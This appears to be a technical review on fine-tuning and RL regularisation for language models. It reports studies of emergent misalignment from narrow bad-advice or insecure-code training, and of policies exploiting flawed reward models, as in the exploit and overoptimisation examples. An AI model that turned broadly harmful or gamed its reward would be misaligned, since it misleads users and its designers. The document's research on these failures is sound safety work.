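The earlier model with features $(1,\,0.1)$ shows how these findings could fit together. Here the first feature stands for harmful advice in general and has strength 1 on every prompt. The second stands for harmful medical advice and has strength 0.1 on medical prompts and 0 on all others. The output is the tendency to give harmful advice, and its target is 1 on the medical training prompts.

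| | General solution | Narrow solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights on the two features | 0.99 and 0.099 | 0 and 10 |
| Output on medical prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Output on other prompts | 0.99 | 0 |
| Norm of the weights | 1 | 10 |
| Largest change in medical output from shifting the weights by 10% of their norm | 10% | 100% |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the narrow one needs weights ten times as large and is ten times as sensitive to a shift of the same relative size. As before, gradient descent from zero reaches the general solution, which is the perfect fit closest to that starting point. Weight decay can hardly explain the preference in real models, because it has little effect during fine-tuning.

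The model also suggests why the narrow solution doesn't last. The usual loss for language models keeps rewarding greater confidence. If training continues from the narrow solution without a penalty, each step changes the first weight ten times as much as the second. By the time the medical output has doubled, the output on other prompts has risen from 0 to 0.99.

This illustration assumes that the general feature is ten times as strong, but an account of a real model would have to explain that difference. It also omits the many ways a large model could represent bad medical advice.

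In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. Apparent differences shrank as they evaluated more of the models' answers.

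Changing the data worked better. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and compared ways to keep the effect from spreading beyond medical advice.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% |
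| With 5% random harmless conversations | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| With 5% selected harmless conversations | 1.48% | 52.35% |

The KL penalty also weakened the behaviour that the data taught. Kaczér and colleagues selected conversations whose answers were much less probable under misaligned models than under an aligned one, and left out refusals. With about 270 of these conversations alongside 5,400 examples of bad advice, the model learned the medical behaviour fully and almost none of the general one. Like the random coins in 2% of the levels, these conversations distinguish between two solutions that both fit the original data. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between rows mean little.

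### How general the general solution is

The misalignment spreads unevenly across prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, collected 822 user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far a model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

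This is what we would expect from the kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. But single answers are harder to predict than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the best result, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

Li and colleagues also dispute that all misaligned models share one internal direction for misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that the directions from models trained on different datasets were very similar, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between models trained on medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between models trained on medical advice and insecure code. When they removed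 the insecure-code direction from the medical model, it became more harmful.

Format seems to account for much of this. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice or conversation, misalignment was about half as frequent. The two groups' results are compatible if a general solution covers prompts that resemble ordinary requests for advice, and insecure code teaches the model something partly different. The general solution would then extend beyond the training data but still have limits.

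### The same bias when the training is good

One can reply that good training also depends on this bias. Developers can't show a model every request it will receive, so they rely on the bias to extend helpful and harmless behaviour from a limited set of examples. A model that learned only the narrowest behaviour consistent with its safety training would be safe on those examples but unpredictable on other requests.

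The experiments support this reply. The selected conversations that kept the medical model's misalignment narrow were not about the questions used to test it, so their influence must have spread too. Kaczér and colleagues also selected conversations without using any model trained on insecure code, and these prevented most of the misalignment from insecure code. In the steering experiment with the Llama model, taking a direction for honesty from the original model and adding it to the misaligned model's activations roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

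So removing the bias would be a poor remedy. But the reply doesn't show that the effects of good and bad training spread equally easily. GPT-4o had already been through extensive safety training, yet training on 6,000 coding examples made a fifth of its answers to the test questions harmful. Because the solution is broad, mistakes in the data are also more serious, since a flaw in one domain can affect behaviour in domains that nobody thought to test.

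Developers can sometimes keep the bias and change which solution it favours. In inoculation prompting, they fine-tune the model on the bad examples with an instruction to be evil, then use it without that instruction. The model can fit the bad answers by following the instruction, so training is less likely to make it harmful in general. The same happened when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code. In the medical experiment of Kaczér and colleagues, inoculation prompting halved general misalignment to 9.75% and left the medical behaviour intact.

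### What one would need to know in advance

Predicting which solution training will reach requires a list of the rules that fit the training data and an estimate of how easily the model learns each one. In the datasets of Shah and colleagues, counting each rule's thresholds correctly ranks the rules by ease of learning. In a pretrained model, ease of learning depends on the features the model already has. Shah and colleagues cite work by Hermann and Lampinen, who found that training strengthens a network's reliance on useful features that are partly readable from its activations before training begins. Researchers could measure how readable a suspected feature is, but they can't do this for a rule they don't know about.

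One would also need to know which training examples separate the rules and how much loss or reward depends on them. A small share of such examples can be enough, as with the coins, but the mazes show that the share needed varies by task.

Whether the favoured solution helps or harms depends on the inputs the model later receives and what its designers want it to do with them. Activations before fine-tuning give some information about this. Zhang and colleagues used them to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions, after fitting the prediction to scores from models that were already fine-tuned. Li and colleagues' distance needs no such scores, but it only ranks prompts and doesn't give the overall level of misalignment, which varies widely. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions after training on insecure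 code and to 26% after training on bad security advice.

Listing the possible rules is probably the hardest part. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin and the end of the level coincided, because they had arranged it. But according to Li and colleagues, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident.

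## Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

An RL policy learns only from its own samples, so if it settles early on one way of earning reward, it may never find a better one. Developers can delay this settling by adding an entropy bonus.

The entropy of a policy $\pi$ in a given situation is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is zero when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of $\log N$ when all $N$ actions are equally likely. With an entropy bonus of weight $t$, training maximises the expected reward plus $t\,H(\pi)$.

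### Where the reward and the bonus cancel

Take a problem with a single step, in which action $a$ earns the reward $r(a)$. If $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward, the two pushes on the logit of action $a$ are

$$\underbrace{\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)}_{\text{reward}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{-\,t\,\pi(a)\,\big(\log\pi(a)+H\big)}_{\text{bonus}}$$

They add up to zero for every action when $r(a)-t\log\pi(a)$ is the same for all actions, so the optimum is

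$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{r(a)/t}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/t}}$$

At this point the reward still pushes towards better actions, but the bonus cancels that push exactly.

Suppose a language model chooses among 50,000 tokens, of which one earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. With $t=0.1$, the right token is 22,026 times as likely as any wrong one. But there are 49,999 wrong ones, so the right token has a probability of only 0.31. The reward then pushes the right token's logit up with a strength of 0.21, and the entropy bonus pushes it down just as strongly.

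| Weight of the bonus | Probability of the right action, 10 actions | Probability of the right token, 50,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | over 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

An entropy weight that barely reduces expected reward with ten actions can therefore outweigh the same reward in a language model. The change is also abrupt as the weight increases, because the weight appears in an exponent.

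### Keeping alternatives alive

The reward's push on an action is proportional to the action's probability, so it is weak for a good action that the policy rarely takes. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and has probability 0.001, while another gives 0.5 and has probability 0.999. The reward pushes the better action's logit up with a strength of only 0.0005. An entropy bonus with $t=0.1$ adds 0.0007, more than doubling the push. Once the better action becomes the more likely one, the bonus pushes its logit down, but the policy still settles at choosing it 99.3% of the time.

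Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found that an entropy bonus can help even without sampling noise. They trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another, and they computed every gradient exactly. Without the bonus, the agent settled on the smaller reward from about 25% of the starting points. The objective was almost flat around that solution, and a valley of worse policies separated it from the better one. When they added the bonus and gradually reduced it during training, no run settled on the smaller reward.

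Ahmed and colleagues also varied the randomness of policies for simulated robots directly, without an entropy bonus. In two environments, Hopper and Walker, more random policies could be trained with learning rates ten times as large and ended with two to eight times the reward. They attribute this to a smoother objective, whose curvature fluctuates less during training. In HalfCheetah, a third environment with similar mechanics, randomness hardly affected the curvature or the final reward.

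### Entropy collapse in reasoning training

Language models often lose most of their entropy when developers train them with RL on mathematics or programming. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 steps, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 steps.

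They explain the collapse by deriving how one policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the entropy:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Here $A(a)$ is the advantage, the amount by which an action scores above the policy's average. Reinforcing an action that is already likely lowers the entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. A pretrained model's likely answers are right more often than its unlikely ones, so training mostly lowers the entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a narrower policy finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower range of behaviour.

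The right-hand side of this formula is also $\eta$ times the inner product of the entropy's gradient and the reward's gradient. So whenever training on reward lowers the entropy, an entropy bonus opposes the reward to first order. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a bonus would have opposed the training objective for that whole run, at least in terms of the logits.

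Performance $R$ and entropy $H$ in their runs closely followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

with two constants, $a$ and $b$, for each combination of model and data. One can read $e^H$ as the effective number of tokens the model chooses among at each position. Performance then rises in a straight line as this number falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ when only one choice is left. By fitting the formula to the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the final scores of the Qwen models with average errors of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

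Both curves flatten over the same steps, so the good fit doesn't prove that lost entropy causes the plateau. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other studies, with different models or data, found different patterns. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which training a model to lower its entropy improved its performance.

Shen (2025) proves in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* that the length of the reward's gradient with respect to the logits is at most twice the policy's entropy, so learning stops when entropy reaches zero. A policy that always gives the same answer has no other answers to compare it with. This is harmless if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the policy can't learn a better one.

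### Why a plain bonus fails or explodes

The obvious remedy for entropy collapse is a bonus on the entropy of every token. Cui and colleagues found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model performed no better than without the bonus. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026), a weight of 0.05 drove the policy to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a plain bonus often led to incoherent text.

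Vocabulary size is only part of the problem. A correct answer may earn its reward once, whereas the bonus applies to every token. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and that ten of the 50,000 possible tokens are acceptable at each position. If the bonus is the weight times the entropy summed over all positions, the formula for the optimum applies to whole answers. Correct answers then have a probability of one half when

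$$t=\frac{1}{1000\,\ln(50{,}000/10)}\approx0.00012$$

and practically zero when $t=0.001$. Shen's bound on the reward that a policy can lose to the bonus grows in the same way with the length of the answer and the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

Training code for language models often applies the whole answer's score to each token and adds the entropy bonus token by token. Larger weights on the bonus are then safe, because the full score depends on each token choice. But a token that ruins the answer lowers the expected reward only by the amount the model would otherwise have earned. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, that amount is 0.2. With a weight of 0.01, the ratio of reward to weight is 20, the same as for a reward of 1 and a weight of 0.05.

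Suppose now that only one token is right at each of 1,000 positions. Each right token gets a probability of 0.9999, but over 1,000 positions this introduces an error into about 10% of the answers that would have been correct, so the success rate falls to 18%. A wrong token then reduces the expected reward by less, so the probability of each right token falls to 0.9993 and the success rate to under 10%. At that rate, the bonus outweighs the reward, and the probability of each right token drops to 0.23. With a bonus weight of 0.005, none of this happens. The calculation is crude because it treats all positions alike, but it shows how a small change in the weight can make entropy explode in a run that would otherwise be stable.

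In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about accumulating errors. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability goes to invalid tokens at each step, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens contains none is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. They tested this by varying the maximum answer length for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On competition mathematics, entropy bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every weight they tried hurt at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, from 64.12% to almost zero, at a limit of 512.

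A plain bonus also adds little useful exploration when good actions are very rare. Shen trained policies on an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when only one was. Even a uniform policy would try that action only once in 100,000 attempts on average. In a language model, most of the tokens a uniform policy picked would also produce nonsense.

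### Targeted entropy methods

Since 2025, researchers have tried to preserve entropy only where it is useful. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's entropy is higher at tokens that plan or change the direction of its reasoning than at tokens that carry out a step. It recommends regularising individual tokens instead of whole answers.

Cui and colleagues focus on the tokens that lower entropy most. At the start of training, the mean covariance of the top 0.02% of tokens was 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method removes 0.02% of tokens from the update, chosen at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov keeps all tokens but penalises changes to the probabilities of the 0.2% or 0.02% with the highest covariance. Neither method rewards entropy directly, so neither pushes probability towards nonsense. Once entropy had levelled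 off in ordinary training, it stayed more than ten times as high with KL-Cov.

Huang and colleagues keep the bonus but restrict it to plausible tokens. Their TRE-P version uses the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. If one token holds that much, the bonus is zero. Shen's method, AEnt, leaves out the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and adjusts the bonus's weight during training, raising it when entropy is too low and lowering it when too high.

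The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for Cui and colleagues and for Shen are averages over seven and six mathematics tests.

| Study and model | No entropy control | Plain bonus | Targeted method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 38.6 | – | 40.6 (KL-Cov) |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen 32B | 45.8 | – | 52.2 (KL-Cov) |
| Shen, Qwen 1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 (AEnt) |
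| Shen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 (AEnt) |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 (TRE-P) |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen 7B, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 (TRE-P) |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen 7B, mathematics | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 (TRE-P) |

All the targeted methods improved accuracy, though mostly by only one to three points. Shen chose the best version of each model by its test scores, which inflates the results. Huang and colleagues found smaller gains from KL-Cov than from their own method, but they applied the KL-Cov penalty to 20% of tokens, at least a hundred times the share that Cui and colleagues used.

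The reasons for the gains are less clear. Removing a third of a 150,000-token vocabulary lowers the logarithm of its size by only about 3%, so Shen's bound can't explain much of AEnt's advantage over a plain bonus. In a separate comparison, adjusting the weight gave about the same accuracy as keeping it constant, but it prevented entropy and answer length from growing out of control.

Researchers also disagree about where entropy is worth keeping. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) proposes sustaining it in successful answers and reducing it in failed ones. *PAEC* (2026) warns that methods which ignore supposedly unimportant tokens may discard useful information. In tests by Huang and colleagues, updating only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy lowered the score in two of six comparisons. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* found that several methods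 kept entropy at a moderate level but still performed much worse than its own method, which also controls how entropy changes over time. Clipping rules also change entropy, according to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### When an opposing bonus improves the result

An entropy bonus can raise the final reward, even though it opposes the reward at each step, if the policy would otherwise settle too early. In Shen's first experiment, the policy under ordinary training had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its test score stopped improving at about the same time. With AEnt, the score kept rising. It matched the best score of ordinary training after 35 hours of computation instead of 57, and peaked after 69. If the model's likely answers are already mostly right, there is less to gain from exploring others, which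 may be why lowering entropy helped in the study by Agarwal and colleagues.

The extra probability must also go to actions that have a real chance of earning reward. Any of the four moves on the grid could lead to reward, but only a few tokens at each position in a language model can, so the bonus has to exclude the rest or be very weak.

Finally, training must be able to undo the harm done by the bonus. In the example with 50,000 tokens, lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the right token's resting probability from 0.31 to 0.9999, so a temporary bonus need not do lasting harm. Ahmed and colleagues reduced their bonus this way. But after an entropy explosion, removing the bonus may not be enough, because a model that writes only nonsense earns no rewards that could help it recover.

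A higher reward can still be a worse result for the designers. Huang and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on general requests, using a second model's scores as a stand-in for human preferences. TRE-P raised the average score from 3.24 to 3.88, but scores on the scoring model's training data ranged only from −3.5 to 4.0. An average so close to the top of that range may mean the trained model had learned to exploit the scoring model, a possibility Huang and colleagues did not examine.

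Conversely, more entropy could help the designers without raising the reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. A reward that counts only correct answers does not favour uncertainty in a model that is likely to be wrong.

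## KL penalties towards a reference model

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, so text that the reference model almost never writes stays improbable. A plain entropy bonus spreads probability over all text, including nonsense.

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to an answer $y$ to some prompt, and $\pi_0(y)$ the probability under the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

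$$D(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Making an answer certain costs $\log(1/q)$ nats if its reference probability is $q$, so an answer with reference probability 0.001 costs 6.9 nats. With a penalty of weight $b$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-b\,D(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

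*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a reward for answers that are likely under the reference model.

### Where the reward and the penalty cancel

As with the entropy bonus, the reward's push on the logit of answer $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$. The penalty adds the push

$$-\,b\,\pi(y)\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-D\Big)$$

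When RL begins, the policy equals the reference model and the penalty exerts no push. The push grows as the policy moves away, until the two cancel for every answer. This requires $r(y)-b\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to be the same for all answers, so

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. To see that this is the maximum, one can rewrite the objective as $b\log Z-b\,D(\pi\|\pi^*)$, the step behind a short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026). Only the last term depends on the policy, and it vanishes when $\pi=\pi^*$.

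Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/b}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. A smaller $b$ makes the evidence stronger. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the answers with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be undesirable in a language model even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because designers also want fluent and varied text. On this view, the penalty helps define the intended target.

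Suppose a good answer has a reference probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. With a KL coefficient of $b=0.1$, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$ and its probability reaches 0.96. With $b=0.5$, the factor is only 7.4 and the probability reaches only 0.007. The probability equals one half when $b=1/\ln 999\approx0.145$.

### Rare exploits and rare good answers

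Suppose there is also an exploit, an answer that is worth nothing to the designers but earns a reward of 2 because the reward function is flawed. Its probability under the reference model is one in a billion.

| Weight $b$ | Probability of the good answer | Probability of the exploit | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | practically 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.00002 | 0.13 |
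| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 2.00 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the average reward keeps rising, but the value to the designers rises and then collapses. At $b=0.1$ the penalty opposes the training objective and helps the intended target. It helps only because the exploit is a million times rarer than the good answer under the reference model. If there were no exploit and the good answer were as rare as the exploit is here, the same penalty would hold the good answer's probability at 0.00002.

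The calculation with $b=0.5$ also applies when the reference model is wrong. If that model gives a wrong answer 99.9% of the time, the trained policy still gives it 99.3% of the time, even though the reward correctly favours the right answer. Here the penalty opposes both the objective and the target. *SAGE* (2026) argues that this happens in reasoning models, where unusual but correct lines of reasoning stay suppressed even when they earn reward.

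A KL penalty towards an overconfident reference model can stop a policy from learning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested a reference policy whose average actions achieved 60% of the best performance. When the experiments reduced the spread of its actions, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and returns stagnated or collapsed. For Gaussian policies, the KL penalty for shifting the mean action is inversely proportional to the reference variance, so a standard deviation ten times smaller makes the penalty for the same shift a hundred times larger.

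### Over-optimising a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy exploits the reward model's errors. They replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the proxy scores and tracked the gold score.

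The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, it closely followed

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The square root is a natural unit. If rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives an average reward gain of exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. The gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so their peak came later and was higher. The size of the policy made little difference to where the peak came.

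Gao and colleagues trained most of these policies without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, the gold score still depended only on the distance $d$. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would. At equal distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores. Theory predicts the higher proxy scores, since $\pi^*$ has the highest proxy reward possible at its distance from the reference model. The extra reward apparently came from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

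If the result holds generally, a KL penalty limits over-optimisation but doesn't redirect training towards better policies. Developers also can't see the gold score when they choose how far the policy should move from the reference model, whether they set a penalty or a stopping time.

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which fit the policy to human comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the same formula fits these algorithms, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

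Collecting new comparisons may help more than strengthening the penalty. Gao and colleagues calculate what happens if a new reward model is trained in each of $k$ rounds, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances add up. The gold score at distance $d$ is then $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round, and its peak is $k$ times as high. They point out that this can't hold for arbitrarily large $k$.

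### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A small KL divergence from the reference model does not always keep reward errors small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with practically no gain in utility.

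For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference model, for every $t$ above 1. A policy can raise this probability to $10/t$ and otherwise behave like the reference model. Errors above $t$ average $2t$, so the proxy reward rises by about 20 regardless of $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability of a larger error | Probability under the policy | KL divergence |
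| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.00001 | 0.00015 nats |

In the second row, the policy behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time. If the probability of an error larger than $t$ were instead $e^{-t}$, raising the average error by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 17 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises utility without limit.

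They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for extreme inputs to the larger model and found none that would raise the average reward much for a small KL divergence. Using the best input 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These tests measure the reward, not its error, and the independence assumption probably fails in practice. The theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist, and training with a fixed penalty may well find other policies instead.

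A bounded reward rules out this failure. Pinsker's inequality implies that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of $D$ nats from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$.

### A reference model that only imitates

Designers might trust the people whose text trained the reference model, but the KL penalty measures the policy's distance from the model itself. Suppose those people would never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.01. A policy that copies the model incurs no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

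In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that this gap can be serious for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which is a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses about how people behave. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Data from before the event can't separate the two, so their relative weights stay the same. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original hypothesis's weight, and a policy can switch to it with a KL divergence of about 14 nats. More training data doesn't remove the problem, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

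Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real model by training an agent to play a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They had trouble tuning a fixed penalty, so they gave the agent a total KL budget for the whole conversation.

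With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns, after which the reference model itself tended to continue the silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence with moderate success. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents in 85% of comparisons, and to those of the 20-nat agents in 89%.

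A KL limit of 10 nats per conversation lets a policy always do something that happens once in 22,026 conversations under the reference model. Real teachers would probably be silent in this way even less often. A small average penalty per token is poor evidence of safety, because one heavily penalised switch can change everything that follows. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, since the agents' strategy was simple for reasons other than its high reward.

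Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns it, and assigns the leftover probability to asking for human help. If the true description of the trusted people is among those hypotheses, any policy that stays close to this model stays at least as close to the people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

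### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}-1$$

The chi-squared divergence increases much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favours something that is rare under the reference model. In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 100 at both thresholds, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. For errors with even heavier tails, the chi-squared divergence can shrink to zero too.

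Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. If $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ are the policy's gains in proxy and true reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta R\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\left(\Delta\tilde R-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

So if the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has risen, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy makes it positive. The theorem suggests penalising $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with a weight of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation.

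In the example with the exploit, the good answer gets more than half the probability only if the KL weight is between about 0.07 and 0.145. With a penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, any weight between about 0.00003 and 0.03 works. At the weight the theorem suggests, about 0.00006, the exploit gets 0.06% of the probability. The range is wider because the chi-squared optimum multiplies reference probabilities by a factor that grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. This also makes it harder to learn a good answer that is as rare as the exploit.

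Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare the policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. A standard KL penalty compares the policies' choices in each situation, but small changes in these choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses led to dangerous glucose levels. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

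| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
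| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Switching the penalty from choices to occupancy produced most of the improvement in the glucose simulation, while switching from KL to chi-squared brought a large further gain only in the gridworld. In RLHF, where the model gives a single answer, comparing choices is equivalent to comparing occupancy, and the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight for each method by its true reward, which developers normally can't measure. They expect occupancy to matter more when language models act over many turns or use tools.

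### Training without a penalty

Some reasoning models have recently been trained without the KL penalty, as in the 11 runs by Cui and colleagues that showed entropy collapse. The reward in this training comes from checking the answer, so there is no learned reward model to over-optimise, and a reward of 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails. A flawed checker can still reward wrong answers, however. Another reason to leave out the penalty is that a policy may need to move far from its reference model to learn new ways of reasoning.

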